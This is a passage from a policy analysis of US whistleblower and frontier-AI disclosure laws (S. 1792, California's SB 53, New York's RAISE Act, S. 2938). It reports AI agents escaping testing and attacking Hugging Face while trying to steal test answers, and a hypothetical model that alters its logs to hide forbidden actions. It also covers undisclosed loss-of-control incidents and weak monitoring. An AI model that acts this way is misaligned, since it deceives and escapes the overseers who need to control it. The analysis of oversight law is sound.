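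Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S. 1792, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report two kinds of problem:

- *An AI violation* is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.
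- *An AI security vulnerability* is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art.

Security lapses are easier to report, because the worker doesn't have to show that the danger is substantial or that the company has responded badly. An engineer who finds a leading model's weights on a poorly protected server can just report that. But the definition of a security lapse is about people acquiring AI, so if a model breaks out by itself, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face, an employee would probably have to report it as an AI violation.

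A report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member or committee of Congress. It can also go to the worker's supervisor, or to someone else at the employer who seems to have authority to investigate or fix the problem. The worker's belief can be wrong, as long as it was reasonable. The list of recipients does not include journalists, campaign groups or other companies.

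An engineer whose employer fired them after such a report would proceed as follows:

1. The engineer complains to the Department of Labor, which applies the rules for airline whistleblowers. The engineer has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company then has to prove that it would have fired the engineer anyway.
2. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and the engineer isn't to blame for the delay, the engineer can sue in federal court and have a jury trial.
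3. If the engineer wins, the company must give the job back with the same seniority, pay twice the lost wages with interest, and pay compensation that includes legal costs.

The rule about proof matters because employers nearly always offer another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a law that made her prove retaliation was the only reason she was fired would be almost useless to her.

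Workers could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into private arbitration. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could not have stopped a former researcher from warning Congress about a specific danger, though they might still have stopped the researcher from criticising the company in a newspaper.

### California's narrower law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but it covers far fewer people. The state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deadly losses of control or thefts of model weights that cause harm.

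| | S. 1792 (federal bill) | SB 53 (California law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees and contractors | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| How serious it must be | "Substantial and specific" | A single incident could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion |
| Outsiders who can receive the report | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress | The state attorney general, federal authorities |
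| Anonymous channel inside the company | Not required | Required of large developers, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Contracts that forbid protected reports | Unenforceable | Illegal |
| Help before the case ends | No specific provision | A court can temporarily block the retaliation |

It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow reading could include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

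SB 53 might not protect the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example either. The cyberattacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so the tester would need to show that the attacks could seriously hurt more than 50 people. The law's category for cyberattacks also covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and a person would be behind these attacks. Under S. 1792, the tester would have a good case.

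California's law, SB 53, is better in other respects. FindLaw's text of the whistleblower section shows that the law bans restrictive contracts themselves, so an employee doesn't have to break one to learn whether it is valid. The law also lets every employee, covered or not, report violations of its disclosure duties.

### Why both camps signed

*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Chris Coons's office, lists the safety groups Encode and the Center for AI Policy among the bill's first six endorsers, along with specialist whistleblower organisations. Three antimonopoly groups joined them in the 22-group letter of 10 June.

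Safety advocates wanted the government to hear about dangers early. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said the engineers and researchers closest to AI systems "are the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities or safety gaps". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy stressed that the federal government needed accurate information about the dangers.

The antimonopoly groups' reasons are harder to establish, because the letter doesn't mention monopoly. But it does describe one of their frequent complaints, that powerful companies can hide what they do. Chuck Grassley's office quotes the letter's claim that insiders' disclosures, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", had given the public and policymakers the evidence they needed. The bill would also protect an employee who reported that an AI company had broken antitrust law, because its definition of an AI violation includes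 any breach of federal law committed while developing AI.

The other antimonopoly reason is employers' power over workers. OpenAI's exit agreements used employees' own earnings to keep them silent. Two labour organisations, the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA, signed the letter. If only a few companies build frontier models, a researcher blacklisted by one has few other places to work. This is probably not much of a threat to famous researchers, whom several companies would like to hire, but it is more serious for contractors and for foreign employees who need an employer to sponsor their visas.

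### The dismissals at OpenAI

The danger of retaliation became much more concrete around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity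 incidents’*).

Each of them also gave a separate account:

- *Korbak* was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- *Balesni* had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
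- *Wang* said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) uses the case to argue against voluntary oversight. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent evaluators. This is an advocate's view, as Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues. Progressive campaigners reacted similarly. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes one who contrasted Altman's calls for a slowdown with his allegedly firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

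The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not shown what information the researchers mishandled. Disappearing messages would help someone leak secrets, but many people use them for privacy, and they make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Such a promise would matter less if federal law already protected those employees.

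### Whether the bill would have covered an evaluator

S. 1792 would probably not have protected most of these communications. METR is not a regulator, a law enforcement agency or part of Congress. Korbak's best argument would rest on the clause about internal reports, which covers "another individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so its staff might qualify. But a judge could easily decide that an independent evaluator investigates a company without working for it. The chats with Greenblatt would be even harder to bring under that clause, unless OpenAI had given him a similar role.

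Korbak would also have needed to reasonably believe that his messages to METR reported a security lapse, a breach of federal law or a danger that OpenAI was failing to deal with. Negotiating an agreement with other companies, as Balesni did, isn't obviously a report of anything. By their own accounts, the three were doing their jobs, and the bill protects ordinary safety work only when it includes reporting one of these problems. SB 53 would not clearly have helped them either, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among those who can receive a report.

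Evaluators' staff have a similar problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that an evaluator's employee might discover that a developer had misrepresented test results, but would not be the developer's employee or contractor. They would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would protect METR staff who report on OpenAI, but Congress would also have to add evaluators to the list of those who can receive protected disclosures in order to protect OpenAI staff who talk to METR.

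### Objections to the bill

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and a badly written law might let a disgruntled employee take them to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold answer that S. 1792 protects only reports to officials and within the company. This is a good answer, but it means that a worker whose reports are ignored by both cannot safely go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. That would have made the bill more useful to the people who wrote the "Right to Warn" letter, but it would also make the trade-secret objection much stronger.

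Another worry is that "danger" is too vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, so courts already know how to apply it. The standard also excludes a lot, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee could report a test in which a model helped design a weapon, but probably not a general belief that superintelligence will kill everyone.

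The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is more troublesome. Gitau and colleagues say it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would make workers prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. This overstates the burden somewhat, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But a company could still point to a minor precaution and argue that nobody could reasonably believe it had failed to respond. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this problem without protecting complaints about trivial risks.

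The most serious objection is that enforcement would be weak. The Department of Labor would hear complaints first, and Gitau and colleagues note that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. The bill partly addresses this by letting workers go to court after 180 days.

Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If one of them spent a year out of work and a court counted only the cash as back pay, double back pay would be about $557,000, so the doubling would only replace that year's lost equity. The engineer might also lose unvested equity from earlier years. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity and to add fines of up to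 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. By comparison, California can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as a large developer.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward for coming forward. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. The success of the SEC's program is therefore only limited evidence that AI employees would come forward without such payments. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defends the omission by arguing that Congress usually creates rewards only when it passes standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

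None of these objections seems to explain why the bill has made so little progress. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry in June 2025. A year later, the Senate's health and labour committee still had not acted on the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Another bipartisan proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, also had whistleblower provisions.

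Even a strong whistleblower law can't make anyone act on a report. In the House Democrats' account, which Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. S. 1792 would have protected the employees from retaliation and let them take the same warning to Congress. But if the company had broken no law, officials might have had no power to intervene. Luskin would therefore let workers report breaches of a company's own safety rules. In California, SB 53 already makes some of those breaches illegal, because it requires large developers to publish and follow their safety rules.

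## Laws requiring AI developers to disclose risks

AI safety and antimonopoly groups co-sponsored two California bills on the most powerful AI models, which is the best evidence that they can work together. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, the groups sponsored SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose what precautions they take.

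### What the sponsors lost after the veto

The CAIS Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would have made developers assess a model's risks before using or releasing it, and keep the ability to shut it down. It would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called such duties "the bare minimum" and pointed out that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

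The bill also contained measures that antimonopoly advocates could support. It would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster that start-ups, researchers and community groups could use. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would also require cloud companies and frontier developers to publish clear prices and avoid price discrimination. Those rules resemble the equal-access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend.

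Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers choose their own precautions and the government can check their claims about those precautions. The report also listed monopolistic markets among AI's systemic risks, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes.

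SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the state Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, according to the California Legislature. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund.

Safety advocates lost more than antimonopoly advocates did. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not ban the release of dangerous ones. Antimonopoly advocates lost the rules on cloud prices but kept CalCompute, a computing cluster, though SB 53 only set up a consortium to plan it. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) lists the cluster before the safety rules among the things the law would achieve.

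The bill became weaker still in its last weeks, after what Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes as lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the late amendments, which included these:

- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.
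- They excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.
- They made companies' assessments of models for internal use confidential.
- They stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

A plan for independent audits from 2030, which was in the July version, also disappeared.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Besides protecting some whistleblowers, it gives a large developer, one above the $500 million revenue threshold, these duties:

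1. *Publish a safety framework.* The company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. The state doesn't set the standard, but the company must follow what it has written.
2. *Report on each new model.* Before releasing a model, the company publishes a report about it. This includes a summary of its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains.
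3. *Tell the state about internal use.* The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that its own staff use.
4. *Report critical safety incidents.* The company has 15 days after discovering one to tell the same office. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

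Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a simpler report on each model. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, by asking a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing all of it with something much closer to California's law. Legislators refused and won back some of their provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026.

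| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
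| New office to oversee developers | No | No | Yes |

The new office may prove the most important difference, because New York could use it to clarify a vague duty without passing another law. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act. But unlike California bills, New York bills don't list outside sponsors, so there is no equally strong evidence that the two camps worked on it together. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

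### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. It has already published its safety framework on its website and filed the disclosures that New York requires.

In February, an AI company's engineers start using its model to write code. The company gives California a confidential summary of the risks but tells the public nothing. Two weeks later, it releases the model to customers and publishes a report on the model's abilities, risks and outside testing.

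Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, staff at an AI developer discover that a copy of its model running inside the company has been altering its own logs to hide forbidden actions. Nobody has been hurt, but the staff conclude the same morning that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That makes it a critical safety incident in both New York and California, so the company must tell New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and California by 16 March.

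The California report can be very short. It has to include the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm. The public can't request a copy, because the state's public-records law doesn't apply. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries of the reports in 2027, but it must leave out trade secrets.

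If the staff had decided that the deception did not materially increase the risk, the company would not have had to report anything. The company therefore makes the first judgement about whether outsiders hear of its failure. A wrong judgement could cost it $1 million in each state, or 0.1% of its revenue in total, if the mistake were discovered.

### Why each camp wants disclosure

Safety advocates value disclosure mainly as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the problem that SB 53 tries to solve: governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reports from developers would help governments decide sooner. Disclosure might also ease the competitive pressure that Askell and colleagues describe, since a company that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to neglect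 its own.

Antimonopoly advocates value the same information for a different reason. If companies must explain their decisions in public, regulators, customers and competitors can object early, which would ease Narechania and Sitaraman's worry that regulators will act too late.

But SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose much of what antimonopoly advocates most want to know. A developer can comply without revealing which cloud company finances it, what it pays for computing or whether its investors can influence its plans. Khan's FTC had to order five companies to provide details of their AI partnerships in 2024, because no law made them publish the terms. Publishing them could also reduce competition, because if Amazon, Microsoft and Google all posted their cloud prices, each could see at once when another raised them and might do the same.

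Training data is another gap. A separate California law requires companies to reveal what data they used, which could help writers and publishers who want payment. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Safety advocates might also find data disclosure useful, for instance to learn whether a model was trained on dangerous biology, but they have less reason to prioritize it.

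### The first year of compliance

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and Midas thought this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

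SB 53 failed a much bigger test in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

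Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the attack probably fell outside the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if all of these are true:

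- *The model used deceptive techniques.* OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which looks deceptive. But it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had just used every available means to solve the task.
- *The developer was not testing for that behaviour.* This was arguably true, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and did not expect them to attack a real company.
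- *The behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.* This was the hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and did far less damage than the laws' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

Without the last-minute amendment that limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, developers might have had to report a loss of control even though nobody got hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill didn't require an injury before a developer had to report an incident, so it might well have covered the attack.

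The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53's narrow scope because it lets the state base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But near misses are some of the best evidence of a risk before it kills anyone. Europe's rules did better in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under EU law, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

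California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used other powers, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and suing it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

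The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older than SB 53. OpenAI has said that it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. Penalties for unfair competition are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court found that the OpenAI foundation and its company each committed one violation for each of 53 undisclosed incidents, they would owe a total of $265,000. The court could find far more violations if it counted each misled customer separately. The Attorney General also wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter much more than the money.

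### What Anthropic's risk report left out

In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lot but withheld some of the most important evidence. Anthropic publishes these reports under its own safety policy, and SB 53 doesn't require so much detail. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also admitted that one of the filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights other troubling admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

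METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

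METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read all 186 public pages would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from suppressing the review. The law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any.

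In November, METR published two more assessments, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much better access to the company this time, but less freedom to describe what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

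A safety advocate who fears a race might accept that reason, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would help every developer do so. But an antimonopoly advocate might point out that the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead. Giving the government the full evidence in confidence could satisfy both, if the evidence reaches officials who can use it. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict who an agency can share companies' internal assessments with.

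### Whether these laws suit the companies they cover

Critics say SB 53 mostly writes the leading companies' existing practices into law. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, several of them had promised to publish safety frameworks. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes the complaint in its headline, and Anthropic supported the bill. A company that already publishes its precautions may gain from such a law because it can tell the public that the state regulates it without having to change much.

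There is good evidence that the industry got the weak rules it lobbied for, since the maximum penalty was cut by 90%. But there is little sign that the rules keep out smaller competitors, because the revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties.

SB 53's defenders reply that it makes voluntary promises enforceable. A company that quietly abandons its own safety framework now breaks the law, even if nobody can prove that it meant to deceive the public. This is an improvement, but the companies write the promises, so the law gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI, for example, relied on ambiguity in a document it had written when it answered the Midas Project.

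ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough" and objected that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, which would leave the state relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The lawsuit against OpenAI supports this objection, because investigators obtained the figure of 80 incidents only after a major attack prompted them to look.

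In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. This could be an attempt at regulatory capture, but it would be an ineffective one if the law's revenue threshold stayed the same, because the new duties would fall mainly on OpenAI and its richest rivals. There would be more reason to suspect capture if OpenAI asked to extend those duties to much smaller companies.

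## Senators who combine antimonopoly and AI safety agendas

A few senators have tried both to weaken the largest technology companies and to prevent disasters from AI, but mostly in separate bills. S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closest to combining the two aims. It would have the government test the most advanced AI systems, but only a small part of it concerns competition.

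Journalists often call such senators populists. The word is most useful in a narrow sense, for someone who presents AI policy as a conflict between ordinary people and powerful companies. Bernie Sanders fits this description best. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), he opposed letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of humanity. Hawley sometimes talks this way too, while Blumenthal usually sounds more like a regulator. A populist in this sense doesn't necessarily care about monopoly, because someone who distrusts AI companies might want to sue or tax them without minding how many there are.

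### Four records

| Senator | Antitrust | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican, Missouri | Investigated Google as state attorney general, 2017; bill to ban mergers by companies worth over $100 billion, 2021 | Licensing framework, 2023; S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act, 2025; bill on hacking by AI agents, 2026 |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat, Connecticut | Joined the states' case against Microsoft as state attorney general, 1998; bill to open Apple's and Google's app stores to competition, 2021 | Licensing framework, 2023; S. 2938, 2025 |
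| Bernie Sanders, independent, Vermont | Bill to break up the largest banks, 2018; call to break up OpenAI, 2025 | Bill to stop new data centres and bill to ban superintelligence, 2026 |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat, Massachusetts | Plan to break up Amazon, Google and Facebook, 2019; bill to ban the largest mergers, 2022 | Letter to OpenAI about safety and whistleblowers, 2024 |

All four senators opposed concentrated corporate power before they took up AI risk, so they probably didn't adopt antimonopoly language just to make AI safety more popular.

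Of these senators, Warren has focused most on antitrust. In 2025 she and fellow Democrat Ron Wyden asked Microsoft and Google about their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also worried Khan's FTC. The bill tracker PRIA does not list her as a sponsor of S. 2938 or of the AI LEAD Act, which would make it easier to sue AI companies.

Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who turned against the moratorium at the last minute, has a stronger claim than Warren to combining the two agendas. She wrote the app store bill with Blumenthal, and in March 2026 she joined both S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act. One title of a much larger draft bill from her office has section headings that closely match those of S. 2938. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who has led several antitrust bills, has applied competition law to AI more directly. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), her Preventing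 Algorithmic Collusion Act would ban pricing software that uses competitors' private data. The ban would help tenants whose landlords all use the same software, but it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### The licence that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal began working on AI together when they led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In September 2023 they announced a short framework for legislation, which Blumenthal called the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023).

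The senators' *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023; text in AGORA) proposed an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release and run a programme for reporting incidents. The framework would also have let victims sue, required developers to disclose essential information about training data, and restricted exports of advanced models to China and Russia.

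The framework's main concession to antimonopoly thinking was a requirement for strong conflict-of-interest rules, to keep the new body's staff from favouring companies they had worked for or hoped to join. Such rules address capture through friendly officials, but the framework did not exempt small developers from the licence or help them pay for it. The word "competition" appeared only in a heading about rivalry with other countries.

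Safety advocates were more enthusiastic. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that risk management "cannot be optional" and asked for specific criteria to decide which systems need a licence. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. S. 2938, which he and Hawley introduced two years later, replaced the licence requirement with a testing programme and an instruction to study licensing.

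### What S. 2938 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) works as follows:

- *Systems covered.* The bill applies to any AI system whose developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in SB 53. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition, but Congress has to enact it.
- *Information.* Developers must take part in the programme. If the Secretary asks, they must hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it.
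- *Testing.* The Energy Department has 90 days to set up the programme. It would offer classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".
- *Release.* Nobody may give outsiders access to a covered system, or publish its weights, without meeting these duties.
- *Fines.* A violation costs at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.
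- *Permanent rules.* Within 360 days, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for federal oversight. It must recommend standards and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing. The programme must also develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

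A company that broke the rules for a year would owe at least $365 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. S. 2938 also has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have the same duties as Google.

Critics think the bill gives the government control over which models reach the public. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the bill's process as "testing and approval before deployment". It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

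The text is weaker than this. It requires developers to take part and supply information, but it doesn't let the Secretary block a model because of its test results. A company could learn that its model was likely to escape human control and still legally release it.

Ball's description might still prove accurate in practice, because the bill doesn't define what counts as taking part or set a deadline for the tests. Officials could keep asking for more information and treat the developer as non-compliant until it arrived. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and notes that it provides no new funding. A shortage of testers would cause delays even if nobody wanted to block anything, and a delay would hurt a start-up with one product much more than it would hurt Google.

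### What safety groups thought of it

The most detailed response from a safety group came from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) says the bill "looks great", apart from "a handful of small issues". It welcomes the duty to disclose before release, the focus on loss of control and the willingness to consider nationalisation. The bill would also set a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development when necessary.

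MIRI identified two gaps in the bill. It doesn't direct officials to plan for superintelligence built abroad, which would be just as dangerous. It also doesn't require disclosure before a company trains a system or uses it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it.

The attack on Hugging Face eight months later showed why the second gap matters. OpenAI was testing the models involved, so a ban on releasing them would not have stopped the attack. S. 2938 defines loss of control far more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Its definition covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers", whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the attack would have qualified. But the bill does not separately require developers to report such incidents. The Energy Department might have learned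 of the attack only from the news, or by asking OpenAI whether one had occurred.

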